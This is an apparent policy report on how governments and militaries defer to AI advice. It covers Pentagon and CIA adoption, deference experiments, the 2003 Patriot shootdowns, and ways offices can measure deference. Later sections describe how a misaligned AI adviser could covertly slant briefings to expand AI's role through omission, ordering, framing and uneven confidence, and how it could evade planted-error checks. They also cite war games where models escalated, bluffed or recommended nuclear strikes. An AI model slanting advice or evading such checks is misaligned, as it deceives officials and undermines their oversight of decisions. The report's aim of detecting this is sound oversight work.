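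Some users find these tools limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official warned against overselling the department's progress. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid chatbot, and that they could neither build agents on GenAI.mil nor connect it to an inbox. The complaint is hard to reconcile with an earlier DefenseScoop report that the department had created more than 100,000 agents, unless access varies greatly between offices. Another official in the same article refuses to see any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once, so AI could affect every paper that reaches that official, even if the tool is weak.

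### The orders to adopt AI faster

In the AI Acceleration Strategy, a January memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Campaign planning is where a military generates and recommends its large options, so if the project succeeds, AI would help with much larger decisions than which weapon to use on a target.

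Other parts of the memo affect the earlier stages. An office that refuses the AI chief's request for data must justify its refusal within seven days. Military exercises that don't use AI meaningfully face a funding review, which gives planners a reason to include AI whether or not it helps them.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers would read this as accepting systems whose aims are slightly wrong, but the passage is about bureaucratic speed, so he may have meant agreement between offices.

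The 30-day rule could make it harder for a misaligned model to build up influence slowly, because each model would have less time before it is replaced. The rule also leaves little time to test each replacement. So far, the department's strategy shows what it intends more than what it has achieved. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the leading projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

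On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection to deploy their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. It added Oracle later that day. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as an expansion from one frontier AI vendor to eight. The earlier vendor was Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was removing after a contract dispute. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the eight had not finalized their contracts and that the announcements gave no date for when the models would be available.

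For this map, the number of different models working on the same decision matters more than the number of vendors. The eight vendors do not amount to eight independent advisers, since Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and several vendors may supply computing for another company's model. If one model summarises the reports and an unrelated one generates the options, the second is less likely to compound a bias in the first.

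### Intelligence reports and civilian policy

Intelligence agencies work mostly at the first three stages, and AI has begun to take over some of that work. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, says in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) that the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human help. Neither article identifies the report's subject or readers, so the report may have been a routine product or an experiment.

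Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts to draft key judgments, though they "won't do the thinking". Key judgments are the short conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and a busy leader may read nothing else. But drafting them involves some of the thinking, because whoever writes the first version decides which finding comes first and whether to call an event "likely" or only "possible". An analyst who edits an AI's draft still thinks, but starts from the findings and wording the AI selected.

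According to Tom's Hardware, Frank Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, with "no human hands" involved. It is unconfirmed whether Maven has begun doing this.

The most detailed account of AI use in British government is *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an investigation for the *New Statesman* magazine. Dunn found that officials use AI to summarise ministers' briefings, that MPs deliver AI-written speeches in the House of Commons, and that an act of parliament contains text from a language model. The Treasury also used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for years ahead.

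The Spending Review is the most important of these examples because it places AI close to a decision about how to divide public money. Dunn writes that the software now "helps decide" how much the government spends on housing, schools and hospitals, which goes further than the underlying fact that it was used to analyse bids. Analysing bids could mean scoring them against one another or pulling figures out of long documents for a human to compare, and only the first would be ranking. Outsiders cannot easily check the details, because most of the dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and MPs Dunn spoke to asked him not to name them.

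His account also suggests that AI can widen what ministers hear. A former senior civil servant told him that in the 1990s ministers were "prisoners of their officials", who had a monopoly on advice. Downing Street set up a data science team in 2020 to inform ministers directly, so that the prime minister could test officials' claims against data. Weber would have recognised this as a ruler's defence against his own staff. An AI adviser could serve the same purpose as long as officials keep producing their own advice.

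British civil servants use AI extensively for ordinary office work. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* reports that more than 20,000 of them used it to draft documents and summarise meetings in a three-month trial. The FDA (2026), a union for senior civil servants, surveyed 2,000 civil service managers and found that 72% had introduced AI to improve their team's work or would like to. Because that figure combines the two groups, it does not measure how many teams rely on AI.

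### China's armed forces

Very little is known about where AI advice enters Chinese military and government decisions. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an article on the Chinese military's official website, describes the US military as using Maven to drive its transformation towards AI. The article shows that the Chinese armed forces follow the American programme, but not that they have a similar system. Stanley's testimony to Congress gives user numbers and names the commands involved, and an analyst would need similar information from China to fill in even the first two stages. Until that is available, an official who hears that Chinese commanders already depend on AI advice should ask which stage the claim refers to and what evidence supports it.

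### The stages AI has reached

| Stage | Documented use | Planned, disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Image recognition in Maven | Intelligence sent to commanders with no human involved |
| Summarising | Office documents and ministers' briefings in Britain | How often anybody reads the originals |
| Ranking | Possible weapons for a given target | Whether AI prioritised targets in Iran or spending bids in Britain |
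| Generating options | Maven can draft courses of action | Whether commanders in Iran used any |
| Recommending | Weapons and timing for individual strikes | Policy or strategy for national leaders |
| Drafting | Reports to Congress, and text in a British act | Military orders above the level of a single strike |

Governments and militaries therefore regularly use AI to collect and summarise information and to draft documents. Its use for ranking options and making recommendations is well documented only for narrow choices, such as which aircraft should strike a target. There is much less evidence for large choices, and none of the officials quoted here describes an AI system advising a president or prime minister on whether to go to war, what to concede in a negotiation or whom to appoint.

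Stanley said in his statement to Congress that Maven provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the deployed operator to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. If so, the President sees a picture of the war that AI has helped to assemble. His statement is the closest that public testimony comes to showing AI advice reaching the President. But Stanley did not say that Maven recommends anything to the President, and sharing a map is very different from giving strategic advice.

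An AI adviser could influence a leader's decision without recommending anything, by writing the summaries that people read before they draft her options. Leaders' offices rarely publish how they prepare briefing papers, so outsiders may not learn when AI starts to do this work. The staff who assemble a leader's daily papers could find out whether it has in an afternoon, by tracing one item from that morning's folder back to the original report.

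## Measuring how far officials defer to AI advice

Tracing a briefing back to its sources shows where AI advice enters a decision, but not whether anybody checked it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, where the boss is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the share of decisions he controls is

(1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose an AI adviser is informed on 90% of decisions. If an official can form her own view on 60% of decisions, she leaves 36% to the adviser (90% of the remaining 40%). If she can form her own view on only 10%, the adviser's share rises to 81%, even though she still signs the same papers under the same law.

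An official's own view has to come from a source other than the adviser. If the same system wrote both the summary she studied and the recommendation that followed, reading the summary adds nothing to *E*, even if she feels well informed or argues with the recommendation.

### How an office stops being able to check

An office with ten analysts might receive 100 AI recommendations a month and investigate 60 of them well enough to reach its own view, giving an *E* of 0.6. *E* can then fall to 0.1 without anyone deciding to lower it.

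| Change | Recommendations a month | Own view reached | *E* | Adviser's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Five analysts leave | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 63% |
| The workload doubles | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 77% |
| Analysts get out of practice, and a third of their investigations fail | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 81% |

The loss of skill comes last here and adds only four or five percentage points, because the adviser already controls most decisions by then. An office that watched only for declining skill would notice the problem late.

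Workload can grow much faster than this. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) uses illustrative figures to compare a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. A staff that could study 100 targets a year in depth could study about one in 180 of the AI system's targets.

A good adviser also gives the official less reason to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss chooses *E*, her chance of being informed about a decision, and learning takes time. If she rubber-stamps the adviser's proposals, she can expect *e*α*B*, where *e* is his chance of being informed, α measures how far his interests match hers, and *B* is the value of her best option. Being informed gains her only (1 − *e*α)*B*, which shrinks as the adviser improves. Suppose the effort of reaching a given *E* reduces her payoff by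 *BE*<sup>2</sup>/2. Her best choice of *E* is then 1 − *e*α. With α at 0.8, if the adviser is informed half the time, she sets *E* at 0.6 and he controls 20% of decisions. If he is informed 90% of the time, she cuts *E* to 0.28 and he controls 65%. Checking less as the adviser becomes better informed is sensible only if she is right about α.

Officials may also defer because they start their own inquiries too late. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to rubber-stamp a document if they did no work before it arrived. The same could happen to a minister who waits for the AI briefing before asking her own staff to look into a question. Having her staff start at the same time as the AI takes more resources, but they may then have an answer before the deadline.

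People may also lose skills they no longer use. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss moral deskilling, an idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Soldiers who repeatedly leave ethical decisions to a machine may lose the ability to make them, and would then have to rely on it. The paper bases this argument on a comparison with muscles that waste away, and its experiment did not test it. A department could test it by giving staff a few cases each year with the AI turned off and comparing their results with earlier ones. Recruits who arrived after the AI did would have no earlier results, so the department would have to compare them with older colleagues, or with what their predecessors could do at the same stage.

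### Experiments on deference

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

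People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure willingness to follow advice rather than bias.

The survey dates from 2022 and its participants were civilians. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% right in practice rounds,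 against 52% for the civilians, but the estimates adjust for this.

Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite error, rejecting good advice. They report it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', but these figures are probably much too high. They write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. However, the 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, or about 520 rounds in total. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice.

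People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' habit is a good one with ordinary tools, but it would lead them to defer to a misaligned adviser that behaves well in tests. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officials might therefore check less carefully as AI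 advisers improve.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the experiment found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying on a single study.

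The experiment compares trust in AI with trust in a human colleague, but an officer could trust the AI less and still approve most recommendations from either without checking them. The effect of added detail is also hard to interpret. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. To separate careful thought from greater trust, researchers would need to show that explanations also lead people to reject more of the bad recommendations.

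Reports from Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli result. A reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed out that operators of an Israeli targeting system called Lavender reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, it was the commanders who deferred to the system when they set that threshold, and a test of individual operators would not detect it.

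Dobos and colleagues found that neither right nor wrong AI-style labels made a statistically significant difference to whether officer cadets decided correctly when to shoot. They showed 81 Australian cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and the cadets clicked a mouse to shoot. Some films had labels on objects, and some of those labels were wrong. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and a sample of 81 could miss a moderate effect.

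The cadets could also see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera, and the West Point cadets in the other experiment could usually see the aircraft's wings. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *E*, the probability that the person in charge learns the facts independently, was high in both experiments. A minister reading about a border incident has nothing comparable to look at. The results are good evidence that officers don't automatically obey a machine, but they provide little evidence about people who defer because they have no other information.

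Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, comes closer to decisions at that level. In October 2023 he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic deliberations. They trusted it more for non-lethal purposes, with some human control and with international oversight. He takes this as evidence that officers don't defer to AI uncritically. But he measured attitudes, and an officer who favours human control can still approve a paper unread at the end of a long day.

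None of these experiments gave officials a language model that writes a whole briefing. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They also expect operators to learn to distrust the models and work around them if the Pentagon rushes its testing. Both could happen in the same department, since an office that has seen a model fail may distrust it while another office still defers to it.

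### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A US Army battery nearby was operating Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and would therefore have threatened the battery. The battery's crew followed their self-defence rules and fired, killing both men in the jet, Kevin Main and David Williams.

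The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself to its own side had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power fault and that the equipment had seemed normal to the Tornado's crew. The investigators also named Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules for opening fire, firing doctrine and training as factors. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which FlightGlobal linked to the battery's communications equipment, so the phrase seems to mean that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer fired without its crew.

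In early April a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and the battery shot the jet down, killing its pilot, Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

The Patriot system's warnings were often correct, so crews who acted on them did not necessarily trust it too much. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that of 11 Patriot engagements by US units during the invasion, nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. A crew who believed a missile was heading for them, with no signal to suggest otherwise, had a good reason to shoot. Those 11 engagements leave out any occasion when a crew doubted the system and held fire, so they don't show how often crews overruled it.

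With working identification equipment, the crew that shot down the Tornado could have known the jet was British, and better communications might have put them in touch with somebody who was expecting it. Faulty equipment and the way the battery was operating lowered their *E* as much as anything in their psychology did. Horowitz and Kahn add that the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

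The crews knew one thing that did not depend on the system. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times for its article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. This would have helped only if the crews had suspected that the "missile" was an aircraft. Coyle proposed stricter rules for opening fire, which would work even when a tired crew did not consider that possibility.

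### The hearing on AI targeting and the Minab school

The public evidence does not establish that the school strike in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, was a modern equivalent of the Patriot shootdowns. At the 16 September 2026 hearing of a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control. Oliverio's report on the hearing linked that warning to an earlier article about the school.

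The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), does not mention Minab. It lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir.

The hearing therefore recorded outside specialists' doubts that an approval amounts to control. It did not show that AI had selected the school, or that an officer had approved the strike because a machine recommended it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should still ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

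Two explanations fit the report that the intelligence was out of date. People may have chosen the school from an old list, in which case deference to AI played no part. Or Maven may have presented the old information as current, and an officer with no other source may have accepted it, much as the Patriot crews did. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what appeared on the approving officer's screen, how long the officer looked at it, what other sources were available and whether anybody objected. Military records might answer most of these questions.

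### Measuring deference in an office

An office can measure its own deference with three figures: how often officials overrule the adviser, how often they are right when they do, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The overruling rate is the easiest to collect, but a low rate alone doesn't show that officials defer too much, because they rarely need to overrule a good adviser. For example, three offices could each overrule 30 of 1,000 recommendations and still differ widely on the other two figures.

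| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overruled | Right to overrule | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser, careful officials | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Good adviser, less careful officials | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Poor adviser, officials who overrule at random | 200 | 30 | 6 | 194 |

All three would report an overruling rate of 3%. Requiring officials to overrule the adviser more often would not help either, since they could comply by rejecting good advice.

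Officials may agree with an adviser because they reached the same answer independently, so not all agreement is deference. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of people predicting incomes and reoffending with AI help, shows how to allow for this. One group never saw the AI's recommendations, and the researchers calculated how often its members would have agreed with the AI's mistakes anyway. An office could do the same by having some staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the advice. If these staff agreed with the adviser's errors 20% of the time, and colleagues who had seen the advice did so 50% of the time, the advice would account for about 30 percentage points of the second group's agreement.

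Judging whether officials were right to overrule the AI is harder. The office can wait to find out whether a forecast or factual claim was correct, but nobody will find out how a rejected policy would have turned out. A panel can compare the two policy options without knowing which came from the AI, though its members need information that doesn't come from the AI, or they will be relying on it too.

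Planted errors avoid this difficulty because somebody knows the right answer in advance. A small team alters a few pieces of advice before officials see them, keeps a sealed list of the changes and stops the process before anybody acts on an error. For military strikes, this method should be used only in exercises. The errors should include wrong figures, misquoted sources and missing options. Missing options are especially important because the West Point experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The team should also include some sound but surprising advice, since an office that rejected everything unusual might catch many planted errors and still make poor decisions.

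Small tests give imprecise estimates. If officials catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Most offices would need to pool their results or run the test for a year.

One way to estimate *E*, adapted from the aircraft experiment, is to ask officials to write down their own answer, with reasons, before they open the advice. Suppose an official can do this for 40 of 200 sampled decisions, and the adviser has an informed proposal for 180. Then *E* is about 0.2 and *e* about 0.9, so the adviser controls roughly 72% of the decisions. The true share may be higher, because people who know they have to write an answer probably think harder than usual.

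A poor score on planted errors is more informative than a good one. Officials who miss a wrong figure or an obvious gap would probably also miss something subtler. A good score shows only that they can find errors other people invented, and a capable adviser with aims of its own might hide its slant better than those people hid their errors.

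## Testing whether slanted advice would change decisions unnoticed

Planting errors in an AI's advice tests whether officials notice them, but advice can be slanted without containing any errors. For example, a defence minister might have to choose between human patrols and an AI surveillance network to watch a disputed border. If her AI adviser favours the network because it would give AI a larger role in defence, its briefing could be slanted in at least four ways.

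| Form of slant | What the briefing does |
|---|---|
| Omission | It reports that the network caught 90% of crossings in a trial, but not that the trial took place in clear weather |
| Ordering | It opens with the network's savings and reaches its breakdowns on page nine |
| Framing | It describes the network as catching nine crossings in ten and the patrols as missing one in ten |
| Uneven confidence | On equally good evidence, it writes that the network "will" save money and that patrols "may" deter smugglers |

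A fact-checker would find no errors in the briefing. The minister could catch the framing and the uneven confidence by comparing how the briefing treats the two options, and the ordering by reading to page nine. Somebody would have to open the trial report to catch the omission.

### Advice from someone with a known bias

Ministers have long taken advice from people with an interest in the answer. An army chief usually wants a bigger army, so a sensible minister approves less than he asks for. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much useful information gets through in such cases. In their model, an adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker does not. He sends her a message that she cannot check, with no penalty for lying, and she then acts. She knows how far his preferred outcome differs from hers.

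Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be any sum from nothing to £100 million, and the adviser always wants £10 million more than the right sum. If the minister believed his figures, he would add £10 million. Knowing this, she would subtract £10 million, so he would add £20 million, and before long she could learn nothing from his exact figures.

He can still credibly tell her whether the right sum is above or below £30 million. She would then spend the middle of the range he names, which is £65 million for the upper range and £15 million for the lower. If the right sum is exactly £30 million, he wants her to spend £40 million, which is equally far from both. If the right sum is lower, he prefers that she spend £15 million, and if it is higher, £65 million, so he has no reason to lie about the range.

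The same reasoning gives the ranges for any bias *b*. In Wolitzky's lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024), the boundaries between ranges follow the rule

*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 2*x*<sub>*n*</sub> − *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + 4*b*,

which makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. A larger bias therefore leaves room for fewer ranges. The table shows the most ranges the adviser can convey and the minister's typical error (the root-mean-square) when she acts on them.

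| Adviser's known bias | Ranges he can convey | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 5 | £8 million |
| £5 million | 3 | £13 million |
| £10 million | 2 | £18 million |
| £25 million or more | 1, so his advice is useless | £29 million |

When the minister knows about the bias, the advice is vaguer, so her spending is less precise. But knowing about it keeps the bias from pushing her spending up, and on average she still spends the right amount.

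### When nobody knows the bias

The protection mostly disappears if the minister is unsure whether her adviser is biased. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he wants £10 million too much and a 90% chance that he honestly reports the right sum. She should then subtract about £1.1 million from whatever he asks for. A biased adviser who expects this adds about £11.1 million to the right sum and gets the extra £10 million he wanted.

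Greater suspicion does not help her much. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is biased, she should subtract £10 million. A biased adviser then adds £20 million and still gets the amount he wants, while an honest adviser's project ends up £10 million short. Exaggeration reveals the biased adviser only near the top of the range, where he would have to ask for more than any honest adviser would.

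With a misaligned AI, she would know even less, because she would not know the direction of its bias. If the bias was equally likely to be upward or downward, she would have no reason to subtract anything. The AI might also be biased on only a few subjects.

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested a related model in a laboratory. An expert recommended one of two actions, and a decision-maker could follow the recommendation or reject both actions. When decision-makers knew that the expert earned more from one action, they discounted recommendations for it slightly too much. When they were unsure whether the expert was biased, biased experts lied more often. Unbiased experts also distorted their advice by recommending the action that a biased expert would not favor, to avoid looking biased, and decision-makers did not discount enough for this.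 An honest AI adviser could develop the same fault if its developer trained it hard never to seem self-serving. It might then argue against an AI surveillance network even when the network was the better choice.

Evidence is mixed on whether people can correct for a bias they know about. Chung and Harbaugh cite a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which people did not discount enough for known biases, and experts who had disclosed a bias felt freer to exaggerate.

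Asking more advisers can also backfire. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a decision-maker who consults experts one after another, at a cost, and cannot tell which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones so that she will stop asking. She can end up worse off with more experts available, or with more trustworthy ones, because each one then tells her less.

### Two persuasion experiments with very different results

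An adviser that hides its bias still has to influence the decision. Two large experiments from 2026 appear to give conflicting results on how well AI can do this.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of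 human persuaders.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. People also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt lied to.

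Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in conditions closer to daily use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income came up naturally, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everybody. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted answers to the same question by 21 percentage points.

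The results are compatible because the covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. When the chatbot did argue, it wrote a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even the users who saw its arguments changed their views much less than those in the open conversation.

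### Whether the results apply to officials

An AI adviser would not lack openings, because officials ask it about the decisions it might want to influence. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They told people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced account or a more favourable one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument and nearly half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the topic and questions were different, but it suggests that slant works much better when people have asked about the subject.

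The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading matters less for a government decision than for an election, because a minister may sign an order the same day they get the advice.

Officials know more about their subjects than most voters, but this helps less than one might hope. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. However, few of the better-informed participants would have known the issue as well as an official who has worked on it for ten years. Officials also hear from colleagues who disagree, while each participant heard only one side. A strict page limit might help too, by removing the AI's advantage in volume, although a shorter briefing leaves more out.

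The choice of AI model may also matter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

All these experiments measured how much AI changed people's opinions or, in one case, their donations to charity. But an AI adviser can influence a decision without changing anybody's opinion. The minister who wants a cheap and reliable border system will still want one after reading the slanted briefing, but she will be wrong about which option that is. Persuasion experiments probably understate this influence, because their participants were not choosing from a list the AI had written.

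Velez and colleagues found that users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. This difference showed up in the average of some 2,000 people, but a single minister could not have detected it from her own impressions. Those users trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and used it about as often, though they were slightly less keen to continue. People in the open conversation noticed the persuasion easily and changed their minds anyway, so noticing a slant does not by itself protect a decision.

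### Leanings in simulated crises

Models might also slant advice without being told to. Researchers have looked for this mainly in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for simulated nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early on, though most of their actions were peaceful, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

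Those models are several generations old, but newer ones also show distinct leanings. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. The options included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

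GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline it won 75%, and its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. But a department that had tested GPT-5.2 only on slow-moving problems would have known little about what it would recommend when there were only hours to decide.

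In a crisis game that allowed bluffing, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its actions. This resembles the enemy in Sobel's 1985 model, who is truthful until the stakes are high. But Claude was bluffing an opponent, as the game allowed, which is not evidence that it would deceive a government it was advising.

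*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt described the decision as a move in a game that the country's leaders expected to win, and it mentioned no moral considerations. In English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 usually recommended one when the country was losing, but never when it was level or ahead. Two governments could therefore get opposite advice on the same question because they had bought models from different suppliers.

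Language also affected what some models recommended. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. A separate test suggested that the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question.

None of these leanings shows a hidden aim. If officials can measure a leaning, they can discount it, as they can the army chief's known bias. But how much they should discount it seems to change with the deadline, the language and the details of the crisis.

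### How many decisions it takes to see a slant

An official could check the adviser's record for a slant by comparing two groups of similar decisions, one in which the cheaper option would expand the use of AI and one in which it would not. A fair adviser should recommend the cheaper option about equally often in both groups. If the rates are 55% in the first group and 50% in the second, the adviser may be favouring AI, or the difference may be due to chance.

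Statisticians often choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If the two rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of cases needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

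The last column below assumes that a government makes 20 comparable decisions a year, ten in each group.

| Recommendation rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 9 |
| 60% and 50% | 380 | 38 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 156 |

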